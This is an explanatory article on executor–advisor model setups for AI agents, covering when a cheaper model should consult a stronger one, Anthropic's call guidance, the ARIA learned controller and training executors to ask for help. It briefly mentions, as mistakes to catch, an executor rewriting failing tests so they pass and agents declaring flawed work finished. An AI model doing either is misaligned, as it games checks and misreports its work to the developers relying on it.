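Anthropic's chart did include the missing run. In *一個 Agent 不該做完所有事*, the newsletter writer circleghost read approximate values off it: 75.5% at $0.75 per task for Sonnet 5 alone, 84% at $1.43 for the pair and 91% at $2.24 for Fable 5 alone. Sonnet 5 alone reached 83% of Fable 5's score at a third of the cost. PGR is about 55% and cost share about 46%, so excess recovery is around 0.09. Misreading the pair's score by one point would change that by more than 0.06, so the pair is at best slightly ahead of random mixing.

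The missing score can't reliably be taken from another source. At launch, Sonnet 5 scored 63.2% on SWE-bench Pro and Fable 5 scored 80.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap* (2026) and *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, respectively. Both scores are more than ten points below those on the advisor chart, so the test conditions must have differed. Comparing the pair's 84% with Sonnet 5's launch score would suggest that the advisor added almost 21 points, but the chart shows a gain of 8.5.

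## When to call: fixed rules and the executor's own judgement

The timing of a call determines what the advisor can read and which mistakes it can still prevent. A developer can set the timing by rule or leave it to the executor. Anthropic combines the two by letting the executor decide when to call, but offering written instructions for coding work that are meant to produce about two or three calls per task. Under these instructions, the executor should call before writing and before finishing, as in the login example, and also when it is stuck or thinking of changing its approach.

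### Before committing to an approach

At the first call in the login example, the transcript holds the user's request, three error messages and the relevant code, but no edits. An advisor reading it can stop the executor from building on a wrong interpretation, such as treating the tests as out of date and rewriting them so that they pass. Such a mistake is easiest to correct now, while the executor has nothing to undo. The call also costs little at this point. Anthropic considers the first call the most valuable one.

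Anthropic counts finding files, fetching a source and looking around a folder as orientation, which the agent does before calling the advisor. The agent should wait until after the call to write, edit or give an answer. If the agent also has a to-do list tool, Anthropic recommends calling the advisor before filling in the list, so that the list follows the advisor's plan.

Calling the advisor before the executor has read anything would cost even less but produce a weaker plan. The transcript would contain little beyond the complaint that the login tests fail. Because the advisor has no tools, it could only list common causes, such as expired passwords or a broken database connection, and the time-zone fault might not be among them. The executor would also have no findings to check the plan against.

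Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured how much missing information an agent can notice before it looks at its material. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured some of the information each one needed. For example, one task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining how short a quick stop is. The agent could ask a simulated human for the missing details. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61% of these details when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

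Unlike an advisor, the helper in this test holds facts that the agent can't find anywhere else. Trinh and colleagues also chose gaps that emerge during the work, so the drop is probably smaller on ordinary tasks. But an advisor that reads only the task description, like the agent without database access, can't point out a problem that only the database would reveal.

### Evidence on opening plans

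Putting a strong model in charge of planning can make results worse if it does more than plan. In *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026) used 199 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. A planner read each question first and could pass it to a solver, which had search tools. The researchers had nine models for each role and tested all 81 possible pairs.

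Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest of the nine models on its own, but the nine pairs that used it as planner all scored about 32% and ranked 71st to 79th. The best pair scored 74%, with Opus as the solver and Ministral 3 8B, a small and very cheap model, as the planner. Opus did worse as planner because, according to the logs, it never called the solver in seven of those nine pairs. It answered from its own knowledge, so neither model searched for anything. Ministral passed the questions on more reliably.

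The finding is therefore more about delegation than planning skill, since Opus mostly skipped the planning. Using a weaker model didn't guarantee good planning either, as the two lowest-ranked pairs had Qwen3 32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 as planners. An advisor can't end a task this way, because its text goes back to an executor that still has the tools. But the advisor can still answer from memory, and if the executor copies that answer without searching, the same failure occurs. On research tasks, an opening call is safer if the advisor suggests what to look up without proposing an answer.

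A plan can help even if no stronger model writes it. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, ran four models in the same harness, the program that runs a model in a loop and carries out its tool calls. They then compared runs with the planning feature on and off. With planning on, the harness asked for a plan before the first action, let the model revise it, and added the current version to the prompt at every turn. The models wrote their own plans. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the results were:

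| Model | Success without plan | Success with plan | Cost per task without plan | Cost per task with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

Only the weakest model's success rate changed by a statistically significant amount. It rose because planning kept the model from stopping early. Without a plan, its median run lasted five turns, and 69% of its runs ended before it had edited any file. With a plan, the median rose to 40 turns and the share without an edit fell to 28%. The two strongest models rarely stopped early, with or without a plan. Planning cut their costs by about 30%, mostly by removing repeated checks after an edit.

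Results on Terminal-Bench, a much smaller benchmark, were similar but less certain. The weakest model gained 4.5 points. Mistral's costs fell by about 40%, but the largest Nemotron's fell by only 4%.

These results complicate the case for paying an advisor to write the opening plan. Part of a weak executor's gain may come from having any plan at all, and it can write one itself for much less. A fair test would therefore compare the advisor's plan with both a self-written plan and no plan. The models in Fan and colleagues' harness planned before reading any files, but they could revise the plan at every turn. An advisor can revise its plan only through another paid call, so it is more important for the executor to read some files before asking for one.

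### When the executor is stuck

By the time an executor is stuck, the transcript contains failed attempts that an advisor can use as evidence. Suppose the executor in the login example skipped the opening call and rewrote the password check twice, but the same three tests still fail with the same errors. An advisor can now infer that the password check is probably not the cause, which it couldn't have done before the first attempt. Calling the advisor at this point can save the executor another ten turns of work on the password check, but the developer has already paid for the failed attempts, and the executor may have to undo its edits.

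Anthropic recommends that the executor call the advisor before changing its approach. The executor may be about to abandon a sound approach because of a small error, such as a misspelled file name, and an advisor that reads the error message can point this out.

A rule for calling the advisor when the executor is stuck has to define "stuck". Anthropic lists recurring errors, an approach that isn't converging and results that don't fit, and leaves it to the executor to recognise them. A program can detect a cruder sign, such as repeated tool calls. The harness used by Fan and colleagues reminds the model to change its approach after five identical calls in a row, and ends the run after eight identical failing calls.

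A developer could have the harness consult the advisor when the agent makes the same call for the fifth time. But an agent that changes one word in each attempt would never trigger the rule, and an agent that does trigger it has already wasted several turns. A lower threshold would react sooner but would also interrupt legitimate repetition, such as checking whether a long job has finished.

Yan suggests rules tied to the type of work, such as always calling the stronger model for a merge conflict, which occurs when two sets of changes to the same code clash. Standard programming tools report these conflicts, so the executor doesn't have to judge how hard the problem is. Rules like this cover only the difficulties the developer has foreseen.

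### Before declaring the task done

A call at the end is the most expensive, but it lets the advisor compare the request with the finished work and the test output. The advisor can catch an executor that stops too early, for instance when the tests pass but a second file contains the same faulty comparison. If the executor chose the wrong approach at the start, the advisor can do little except recommend redoing most of the work.

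Anthropic recommends calling the advisor one last time on difficult tasks, after the edits and test output are in the transcript. Without the test output, the advisor would have to judge whether the code works just by reading it.

Agents leave errors in work they submit as finished. Yan reports that Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes submitted by Devin, the company's coding agent. About 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors or security holes. The reviewer starts without Devin's transcript, so its review isn't quite the same as an advisor's final check. Yan says the method works even when a model reviews its own code. A second look may therefore provide some of the benefit of a final check even without a stronger model.

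A final check helps less if the executor rarely makes mistakes. Hua and colleagues also tested pairs in which one model answered 200 mathematics questions and a critic could send an answer back for up to three retries. With Opus 4.6 answering, accuracy varied by no more than 2.9 points across the nine critics. The best pair answered almost 99% of the questions correctly, which left little for a better critic to improve.

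### Whether executors know when to ask

The opening and final calls can follow a fixed rule, but a call in between usually depends on the executor detecting that it needs help. Kim and colleagues tested this ability in a pilot study before training any of their models. They gave small models an advisor tool, programming problems graded by difficulty, and mathematics problems ranging from primary-school exercises to AIME, a hard competition for American secondary-school students. A model that could detect when it needed help would call more often on harder problems, but call rates didn't rise consistently with difficulty and often fell.

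The untrained version of the main model tended to call less often on harder problems, where it most needed help (the correlation between difficulty and call rate was −0.32). How far into its reasoning it called was unrelated to difficulty (correlation −0.01).

The calls often lowered accuracy, and many of the questions were incomplete. The difficulty of the problems can't explain the loss, because Kim and colleagues ran the same problems with and without the tool.

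At least one call was also unnecessary, because the executor asked the advisor for the price of a pen, which the problem gave as $2.

The pilot covers only small models. Sending the full transcript might prevent much of the loss in accuracy, but it wouldn't make the executor call the advisor on the right problems. Kim and colleagues later achieved that by training their model.

Cognition's SWE-1.5, which was far more capable than the models in the pilot, had the same weakness. According to Yan, it closed only a small part of the performance gap with Sonnet 4.5 as its advisor. The executor limited the quality, so a better advisor wouldn't have solved this. The stronger SWE-1.6 began to benefit from the arrangement, though not as much as Cognition wanted. Yan gives no success rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

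One of Yan's remedies is to require at least one call per task, so that the stronger model judges whether the executor has missed a difficulty. The developer then also pays for a call on every easy task. Yan found that when both models are frontier models, the decision depends mainly on which is better at the work at hand, such as debugging or writing tests, rather than on either model recognising that a task is beyond it.

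A more capable model doesn't necessarily have good judgement about when to ask. When Trinh and colleagues supplied all the missing information, four frontier models of early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts, but they solved only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for it. Each task had three to five gaps, and missing one was enough to fail, so the figures overstate the drop in ordinary work.

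The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant.

Asking too little can cost more than asking too much. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats the decision as a comparison of expected costs. The agent keeps updating an estimate of its chance of success and asks for help when carrying on would cost more than asking. As a simplified example, suppose that a failed task costs $2, and that a call costs $0.50 and always prevents failure. If *p* is the chance of failing without help, the executor should call when

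2*p* > 0.50, or *p* > 25%

Suppose the true chance of failure is 60%, but the executor estimates it at 10%. It carries on and loses $1.20 on average, $0.70 more than the price of a call. If the true chance is 10% and the executor estimates it at 60%, it makes an unnecessary call. The call costs $0.50, only $0.30 more than the $0.20 it would lose on average by carrying on.

Shaikh proves that better estimates limit the excess cost, and identifies confident but wrong predictions as the main failure. A wrongly confident executor won't call the advisor if the decision depends on its own judgement. Sowietzki and colleagues found that self-chosen calls came rarely and late. Unconditional calls at the beginning and end don't depend on that judgement, but in the same study a trained controller balanced success and cost better than any fixed rule they tried.

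### Reminders and mandatory calls

Anthropic has tested whether written instructions can make up for an executor's poor judgement about when to call. The tool's built-in description encourages the executor to call near the start of a complex task and when it runs into difficulty. This is usually enough for research tasks, but executors tend to call too rarely on coding tasks.

In one experiment, if the executor had not called the advisor in its first turn, the developer's program added a short message before the second. The message was a reminder that the executor had not consulted the advisor yet, with a request to do so if the task involved a non-obvious design decision or a possible failure it hadn't ruled out.

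Another experiment used a mandatory rule, under which the executor had to call before its first write, edit or command that changes something. The rule applied even to one-line edits, and Anthropic describes it as "a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment". The main results were:

| Instruction | Executor | Tasks | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder at turn 2 | Haiku 4.5 | Internal behavioural test | About +7 points |
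| Reminder at turn 2 | Sonnet | Internal tests | No measurable change |
| Reminder at turn 2 | Opus | Internal tests | Slight drop |
| Mandatory call | Haiku | Coding | About +7.5 points |
| Mandatory call | Haiku | Web research | About −4 points |
| Mandatory call | Opus | Tasks on which it had called too rarely | About +7 to +10 points |
| Mandatory call | Opus | Mixed workload | Roughly none |

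In runs with a reminder, Haiku consulted the advisor immediately 98% of the time and Sonnet 74%. The extra calls didn't improve Sonnet's success rate.

An early reminder to call the advisor may do harm. On tasks where the executor normally made its first call at turn 7 or later, a reminder at turn 2 coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points. Anthropic warns that the executor may then call before it has read the problem or gathered context, and that this call can replace a better-timed one later. The drop is only correlated with the reminder, and these tasks may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the case against planning before reading.

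Anthropic advises developers to measure when the executor usually makes its first call and to set the reminder for a turn after that. In a web research test where the executor already consulted the advisor in 86% of runs, the reminder increased calls without lowering success. If the developer has told the executor to consult the advisor only when it is really uncertain, Anthropic recommends leaving out the reminder, because the two instructions conflict.

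Under the mandatory rule, the executor doesn't have to judge how hard a task is. This helps Haiku on coding tasks, where it otherwise calls the advisor too rarely. The four-point loss on web research is unlikely to be due to chance, because the test has 1,266 questions and four points is about 50 of them.

Anthropic doesn't explain the loss, and the rule about edits may not have caused it. That rule was part of a longer set of instructions, which also told the executor to call before giving any answer that consisted only of analysis or a recommendation. An executor doing web research seldom edits files, so this instruction may have affected it more.

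With Opus, the rule helped on some tasks but caused unnecessary calls on others, where the first step needed no planning, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Anthropic therefore recommends the rule only to developers who have seen Opus skip calls that would have helped.

Anthropic ran all these tests itself and gives no task counts for the reminder or the coding result, so chance may account for part of those gains. After the tests, it added an exemption for commands that only read files, so the rule it now recommends differs slightly from the one it tested. Anthropic measured the reminder's gain on Haiku 4.5, but its sample code now uses the newer Haiku 5.5, which may call the advisor at different times.

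A developer can also force a call through a setting in a request. Several of the newest Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, don't accept this setting when they act as executors, and Anthropic recommends the written reminder for them instead. For workloads that combine coding with a lot of research, Anthropic suggests keeping the standard instructions, or using the mandatory rule only when the developer's program can already identify the type of task.

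## A separate controller that learns when to call

A developer can also have a separate controller, instead of the executor, decide when to consult the advisor. Sowietzki and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained one called ARIA, which leaves both models unchanged. ARIA learns only a table with two numbers for each situation, one for consulting the advisor and one for not consulting it, and chooses the option with the higher number.

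### Decision points and states

ARIA takes its decision points from Magentic-One, the agent program it runs on. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) explains that the program's orchestrator first writes a plan and then answers five questions before each step: whether the task is finished, whether the work is looping, whether it is progressing, which agent should act next, and what that agent should do. When the work loops or stalls, the orchestrator adds one to a counter. Once the counter exceeds two, the orchestrator considers what went wrong and revises the plan.

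ARIA decides at the three moments already described (before an ordinary step, after a stall and before delivery), and at each it records three facts:

- **Stage:** The first decision point is "frame", the second and third are "explore", and any later ones are "reason". The point just before delivery is always "deliver".
- **Evidence:** This is "none" if the executor has run nothing yet, "error" if its latest output contains a failure signal such as a crash message or a failed test, and "clean" otherwise.
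- **Earlier advice:** This is "yes" if the advisor has already given advice during the task, and "no" if it hasn't.

Each state combines one of four stages, one of three kinds of evidence, and whether advice has already been given, which makes 24 states. Some can't occur, because no advice can precede the first decision point. Sowietzki and colleagues list 17 states when they compare the tables that ARIA learned.

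In the login example, the executor runs the tests and sees three failures before it edits anything. If that is the second decision point, the state is "explore, error, no". After the repair, once the tests pass, the state is "deliver, clean, yes". An executor that had rewritten the tests to make them pass would be in the same state, because "clean" means only that the latest output contains no recognised error. The stages are equally crude, because they are based on the number of decision points, whatever the executor is doing at the time.

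ARIA also does not use the number of calls remaining. The program enforces the limit separately, by replacing every "consult" with silence once the calls run out. A more detailed description could distinguish more situations, but ARIA trains on only about 150 runs, so most rows of a larger table would have almost no data.

### How ARIA fills the table

At the end of a training run, ARIA receives one point if the task succeeded and none if it failed, minus a fixed consultation price for each call:

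*return* = *Y* − *κ* · *N*

Here *Y* is 1 or 0, *N* is the number of calls and *κ* is the consultation price. Sowietzki and colleagues derived the price from measured costs. On SWE-bench, an average call cost $0.0490, and consulting at every decision point cost $0.1663 per task. They multiplied the ratio of the two by a setting, *λ*, which was 0.10 in the main experiments:

*κ* = 0.10 × 0.0490 / 0.1663 ≈ 0.029

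A call is therefore worth making if it raises the chance of success by more than about three percentage points. The threshold was 2.4 points on Terminal-Bench and 1.9 points on τ²-bench. ARIA uses the same threshold at every stage, so the threshold is too low for late calls, which cost more. The dollar costs in the results are the actual costs.

The following invented run shows one update, with *κ* rounded to 0.03. The task succeeds after two consultations. ARIA credits each decision with the final point minus the price of any calls made at that moment or later:

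| Decision point | State | Action | Return credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | frame, none, no | silent | 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 |
| 2 | explore, error, no | consult | 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 |
| 3 | explore, clean, yes | silent | 1 − 0.03 = 0.97 |
| 4 | deliver, clean, yes | consult | 1 − 0.03 = 0.97 |

Each number in the table is the average of all the returns credited to that action in that state. Suppose ARIA had already consulted ten times in the fourth state, and five of those runs succeeded. The average was then 0.50 − 0.03 = 0.47. The new return changes it to

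(10 × 0.47 + 0.97) / 11 ≈ 0.52

If the entry for staying silent in the same state is 0.50, ARIA would have stayed silent before this run and will consult after it. If the task had failed, the return would have been −0.03 and the average would have dropped to 0.42.

The update also credits the silence at the first decision point, which may have contributed nothing. Such accidental credit averages out over many runs if ARIA tries both actions in each state. During training, it therefore chose at random in 40% of decisions at first, and this share fell to 10% over the first 110 runs. In the test runs, it made no random choices and the table no longer changed. ARIA defaulted to silence when the two actions were tied or it had never visited the state.

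### The experiment

The executor was Google's Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning effort, and the advisor was Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort. Sowietzki and colleagues tested them on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 50 Terminal-Bench tasks and 40 τ²-bench telecom tasks. None of these tasks were used to train ARIA. They trained three controllers per benchmark and ran every arrangement three times.

They compared ARIA with the two models working alone and with five other ways of timing the calls:

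- The opening plan used one call, at the first decision point.
- The fixed rules followed the moments that Anthropic recommends: at the start, when progress stalls, and before finishing.
- Constant calling consulted the advisor at every decision point until the calls ran out.
- Under the orchestrator's own choice, the advisor joined the list of agents that the orchestrator could pick for the next step.
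- Random placement decided by a weighted coin toss at each decision point.

All of these except the opening plan had a limit of four calls per task. Costs in the table are for one run through the whole test set, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation of the success rate across the three runs.

| Arrangement | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor-only | 18.0% ± 4.0, $11.48 | 21.3% ± 3.1, $9.76 | 72.5% ± 4.3, $5.07 |
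| Opening plan | 24.0% ± 7.2, $10.90 | 24.0% ± 5.3, $11.34 | 70.0% ± 4.3, $5.69 |
| Orchestrator's choice | 29.3% ± 4.2, $15.77 | 30.0% ± 2.0, $18.47 | 87.5% ± 4.3, $6.16 |
| Random placement | 28.0% ± 2.0, $17.33 | 30.7% ± 5.0, $22.25 | 85.8% ± 5.2, $8.24 |
| Constant calling | 34.0% ± 2.0, $21.39 | 35.3% ± 4.2, $27.94 | 87.5% ± 2.5, $9.01 |
| Fixed rules | 41.3% ± 3.1, $21.50 | 34.7% ± 3.1, $27.47 | 83.3% ± 5.2, $7.13 |
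| ARIA | 48.0% ± 3.5, $22.09 | 34.7% ± 5.0, $24.93 | 93.3% ± 2.9, $7.77 |
| Advisor-only | 62.0% ± 7.2, $45.90 | 51.3% ± 1.2, $60.99 | 98.3% ± 2.9, $22.50 |

ARIA had the highest excess recovery on all three benchmarks: 0.37 on SWE-bench, 0.15 on Terminal-Bench and 0.65 on τ²-bench. It also did better than the routers and cascades in the same study. Its lead on Terminal-Bench was very small, as the orchestrator's own choice reached 0.12 and constant calling reached 0.11.

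### The placement test

A controller could do well simply because it asks for a lot of advice. Consulting at random tests this by keeping the amount of advice close to ARIA's while ignoring the state of the task. At each decision point on SWE-bench, Sowietzki and colleagues consulted the advisor with probability 0.49, which was the share of decision points at which ARIA had consulted it. They kept the advisor, its instructions and the limit of four calls the same.

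| SWE-bench | Calls per task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 2.53 | 28.0% |
| Fixed rules | 2.75 | 41.3% |
| ARIA | 2.78 | 48.0% |

ARIA succeeded in 72 of 150 attempts (48%), while random placement of calls succeeded in 42 (28%). This gap is several times the variation between runs. ARIA also made about 10% more calls, but that is only a quarter of a call per task and can hardly explain the difference. This is the best evidence so far that the timing of advice matters independently of its amount, as Torrey and Taylor had already found with their Pac-Man student.

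The fixed rules achieved two-thirds of that gain without training. ARIA's remaining lead of 6.7 points equals ten of the 150 attempts, which all used the same 50 tasks, so a different set of tasks could shrink the lead considerably.

The test is less conclusive on the other two benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, the call counts matched more closely than on SWE-bench, at 2.42 per task for random placement and 2.46 for ARIA, but ARIA's lead was only four points, less than its own standard deviation. On τ²-bench, ARIA led by 7.5 points, or three tasks in 40, but random placement made 12% fewer calls.

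Constant calling did worse than ARIA on SWE-bench at almost the same cost, probably because many tasks have more decision points than the four calls allowed. ARIA's 2.78 calls at a rate of 0.49 imply an average of five to six decision points per task, so a program that consults at every one will often have used its four calls before delivery. On τ²-bench the same calculation gives about 18 decision points, and constant calling uses all its calls on the first four. Its poor result therefore mostly reflects the effect of calling early, and it solved many more SWE-bench tasks when the limit rose to ten.

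Timing had a similar effect in a separate project, *TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026), where the strong model takes over the task for good. Lei and Huang trained a controller that adds up warning signs in the cheap model's run, such as repeated or invalid actions, and hands over once its score passes a threshold. On 274 tasks from ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household chores, this method solved 159. Handing over at a fixed step, chosen on development tasks, solved 137 at a similar cost. They also found that handing over a little earlier or later could work just as well. If that holds for advice too, a description as coarse as ARIA's may be precise enough.

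### Where the learned calls fall

On SWE-bench, 53.5% of ARIA's calls came just before delivery. On τ²-bench, 82.2% came in the "reason" stage, from the fourth decision point onwards, and only 7% fell in the final third of the run, compared with a quarter on Terminal-Bench. Each controller consulted in only four to nine of the 24 states.

Independent evidence supports concentrating consultations before delivery. ARIA chose partly at random during training, and the program logged the probability of each choice, so Sowietzki and colleagues could compare runs that consulted in a given state with runs that did not. On SWE-bench, consulting before delivery, with clean output and no earlier advice, raised the success rate by an estimated 54 percentage points, with a wide 95% interval of 15 to 85 points. With earlier advice, the gain was 24 points after clean output and 32 after an error. The corresponding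 gains on Terminal-Bench were similar, at 33 and 24 points.

When output is clean before delivery, nothing appears to be wrong, so an executor that calls the advisor only when it detects a problem would never call at that point. Neither would a program that reacts to error messages. The finding fits Shaikh's warning about confident but wrong predictions.

Advice in the middle of a task was harder to judge. In one SWE-bench state, "reason, error, yes", consulting made the next step 35 points less likely to run without an error, but the estimated effect on the whole task was a gain of 23 points, with an interval that just includes zero. Advice may lead the executor to try something more ambitious that fails at first and works later. ARIA can learn about this kind of delayed benefit because it waits for the final result. The estimates cover 35 comparisons with no correction for multiple testing,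 so the pattern before delivery is more reliable than any single figure.

Part of the benefit of consulting the advisor just before delivery may come from the extra round of revision that follows an unfavourable check, rather than from the advice itself. Advice at other moments doesn't bring an extra round. None of the arrangements gave the executor an extra round without the advisor, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. This comparison matters because Fan and colleagues found that just keeping a weak model from stopping early nearly doubled its success.

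The orchestrator rarely called the advisor when the choice was its own. It made 0.41 calls per task on SWE-bench, 0.61 on Terminal-Bench and 0.48 on τ²-bench, although it could read the full plan and record of progress each time. It also called late, making 77%, 64% and 76% of its calls in the final third of the run, compared with 47%, 25% and 7% for ARIA.

Those few calls were still good value on τ²-bench, where they raised success from 72.5% to 87.5% for an extra $1.09 over the whole test set. ARIA solved another 5.8% of the tasks for $1.61 more. The executor's own judgement of when to call may therefore be adequate where it already does most tasks correctly. That judgement fell furthest behind ARIA on SWE-bench, where the executor usually failed.

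### Agreement between controllers

If the table reflects a real pattern in a kind of work, controllers trained separately on that work should learn similar tables. On SWE-bench, the three controllers agreed in 10 of the 17 listed states. When the output was clean, all three consulted the advisor before delivery, whether or not it had already given advice. On τ²-bench, the controllers agreed in 5 of the 13 states that occurred in training, and on Terminal-Bench they agreed in 6 of 17.

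If the three Terminal-Bench controllers had each decided by coin toss, they would all have agreed a quarter of the time, or in about four of the 17 states. They agreed in barely more than that. All three consulted the advisor in only one state, "deliver, clean, yes", and eight of the nine controllers across the three benchmarks consulted it there.

This helps explain the near tie on Terminal-Bench. ARIA and the fixed rules both solved 34.7% of the tasks there, and each solved 12 attempts that the other failed. Constant calling was slightly ahead of both. ARIA cost 9% less than the fixed rules, but the costs of both varied by about 10% between runs. Sowietzki and colleagues attribute the weak result to the variety of the tasks, since a table can help only if similar situations recur. Neither model had ever solved 15 of the 50 test tasks, which left fewer tasks where good timing could help.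 However, Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that every task in version 2.1, the one used here, has been solved.

### Training on similar work

ARIA's training and test tasks didn't overlap, but they came from the same benchmarks. Sowietzki and colleagues also preselected the training tasks. For SWE-bench, they ran both models alone on 100 candidates and kept the 52 that at least one model had solved. For Terminal-Bench, they dropped 12 of 39 tasks because neither model had solved them in six runs. This removes tasks that could teach the controller little, but a developer has to pay for the runs used to select them.

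At the prices in the results table, the selection for SWE-bench would cost about $115 and 150 training runs about $66. ARIA saves $12.86 per 50 tasks compared with randomly mixing the two models at equal success, so it would take about 700 tasks to recover the total of $181. That is a modest number for a company that repairs software constantly. Grading is a larger obstacle, because ARIA learns only from runs whose success a program can check.

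The tables also differ so much between benchmarks that a developer probably couldn't reuse one for a different kind of work. A controller trained on customer service, where the useful calls came mid-conversation, would learn little about checking finished code. Sowietzki and colleagues don't report testing this.

### One model pair in one framework

All the results come from a single pair of Google models inside Magentic-One. The choice of framework strongly affects the two reference runs. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists the same two models working alone on all 500 tasks, in a minimal program whose only tool is a command line. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists them working alone on that benchmark in a standard agent program.

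| Model working alone | SWE-bench, Magentic-One | SWE-bench, Vals AI | Terminal-Bench, Magentic-One | Terminal-Bench, Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.0% | 75.0% | 21.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 78.8% | 51.3% | 70.8% |

Google's own SWE-bench Verified figures are close to Vals AI's. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash* reports 78%, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports 80.6%.

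The choice of tasks can't explain a gap of 57 points for Flash. According to *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a Princeton leaderboard, the 50 test tasks are a random subset of the 500, and a model that solves 75% of the full set would usually score within about 12 points of that on such a sample. The low reasoning effort, the framework or both must be responsible. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, also found that differences between agent programs can be large. Changing only the program around an OpenAI model lowered its score by up to 29.9 points, mainly because it ran out of time.

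For a developer choosing a setup today, this matters more than ARIA's lead over the fixed rules. In Vals AI's test, Flash alone solved 75% of the tasks for $0.28 each. In Magentic-One, Flash with ARIA and an advisor solved 48% for $0.44 each. The two models are also only 3.8 points apart on SWE-bench with the simpler program, compared with 44 in Magentic-One, so an advisor would add very little there.

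The placement test is still a valid comparison because every arrangement used the same models and framework. But the value of a final check depends on how often the executor delivers bad work, and this executor did so in four out of five SWE-bench tasks. In a better program, the most useful time to call might be different, or the fixed rules might do as well as a learned table. This objection applies less to τ²-bench, at least for the stronger model, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.3% in Magentic-One, close to its 99.3% in Google DeepMind's own test. On τ²-bench, ARIA led the fixed rules by ten points and constant calling by 5.8, but with 40 tasks, those leads amount to about four tasks and two tasks.

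## Training the cheaper model to ask

Unlike ARIA, some projects train the executor itself to choose when to call the advisor. Training can also change what the executor asks and how it uses the answer, which a controller can't do.

Kim and colleagues' untrained executors called the advisor on the wrong problems and left facts out of their questions. The researchers split the training into three stages because the skills depend on each other. A better question makes a call more valuable, and the best question to ask depends on how far the executor has got with the problem when it calls.

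All three stages use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization. The model makes eight attempts at a problem, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

### Learning whether to call

The executor first tries each training problem 16 times without an advisor. If it succeeds at most 12 times, the researchers mark the problem for consultation. The first stage then rewards the executor for following the mark:

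*call reward* = 1 if it calls on a marked problem or stays silent on an unmarked one, otherwise 0

The final answer doesn't affect the reward at this stage. The executor can't see which problems are marked, so it has to judge from the problem and its own working whether it is likely to fail. The training set has equal numbers of marked and unmarked problems, so an executor that always calls the advisor earns no more reward than one that never does.

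The reward also doesn't depend on when the executor calls, but the trained executor tended to call earlier on harder mathematics problems. On programming problems, it nearly always wrote a complete program before calling. Kim and colleagues suggest that a small model may be better at judging a program than at writing one.

The mark is a crude signal. An executor that solves a problem in 12 of 16 attempts already succeeds 75% of the time, so advice can add at most 25 percentage points. The mark also doesn't reflect the advisor's ability, so a problem that neither model can solve still counts as a reason to call.

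*RelayLLM* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a related project, shows how much this second weakness can matter. The researchers trained small models to let a stronger model write part of the text in the middle of a solution. They kept only training problems that the stronger model solved in at least five of ten attempts. Without this filter, the stronger model's share of the text rose from 1.07% to 3.30%, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

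### Learning to write the question

The second stage trains a separate question-writer, which starts as a copy of the same seven-billion-parameter model. It reads the problem and the executor's working up to the call. It then writes a private analysis of where the executor is stuck, a question for the advisor, and an instruction about the length of the reply, such as "Answer in 5–7 lines." The instruction is necessary because even a narrow question can get a long answer. The reward is a product of three factors, each 1 or 0:

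*question reward* = *complete* × *short enough* × *correct*

The question is complete if a judge model finds that it can be answered as written. The reply is short enough if it stays under a token limit, and the last factor is 1 if the executor then reaches the right final answer. Failing any of the three makes the whole reward zero, so a complete question gets no reward if the reply runs over the limit. Kim and colleagues trained a separate question-writer for each of six limits, from 512 to 16,384 tokens.

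*Learning to Seek Help* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles incomplete questions without a second small model. The strong model can reply with a request for the missing context, but the executor then loses a point. On factual questions, a four-billion-parameter executor trained this way scored 2.8 points higher than one trained to treat the strong model as a passive source of information.

### Learning to use the answer

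In the third stage, the executor practises with the finished question-writer and the advisor. A reward for correct answers alone could teach it to call on everything and undo the first stage. Kim and colleagues therefore reward the text before and after the call differently:

- Before the call, or for the whole attempt if there is no call: *call reward* + 0.2 × *task reward*
- After the call: *task reward*

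The task reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the text before the call, this gives:

| Problem | Executor's choice | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | Calls | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Marked | Stays silent | 0.2 | 0 |
| Unmarked | Calls | 0.2 | 0 |
| Unmarked | Stays silent | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Following the mark counts five times as much as answering correctly until the cheaper model calls the advisor, after which only the answer counts.

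One of the researchers' examples shows how much work can remain for the executor. An unfair die lands on one face with probability *p*, greater than 1/6, on the opposite face with probability *q*, less than 1/6, and on each of the other four faces with probability 1/6. Opposite faces add up to 7. The task is to find *p*, given that two such dice total 7 with probability 47/288.

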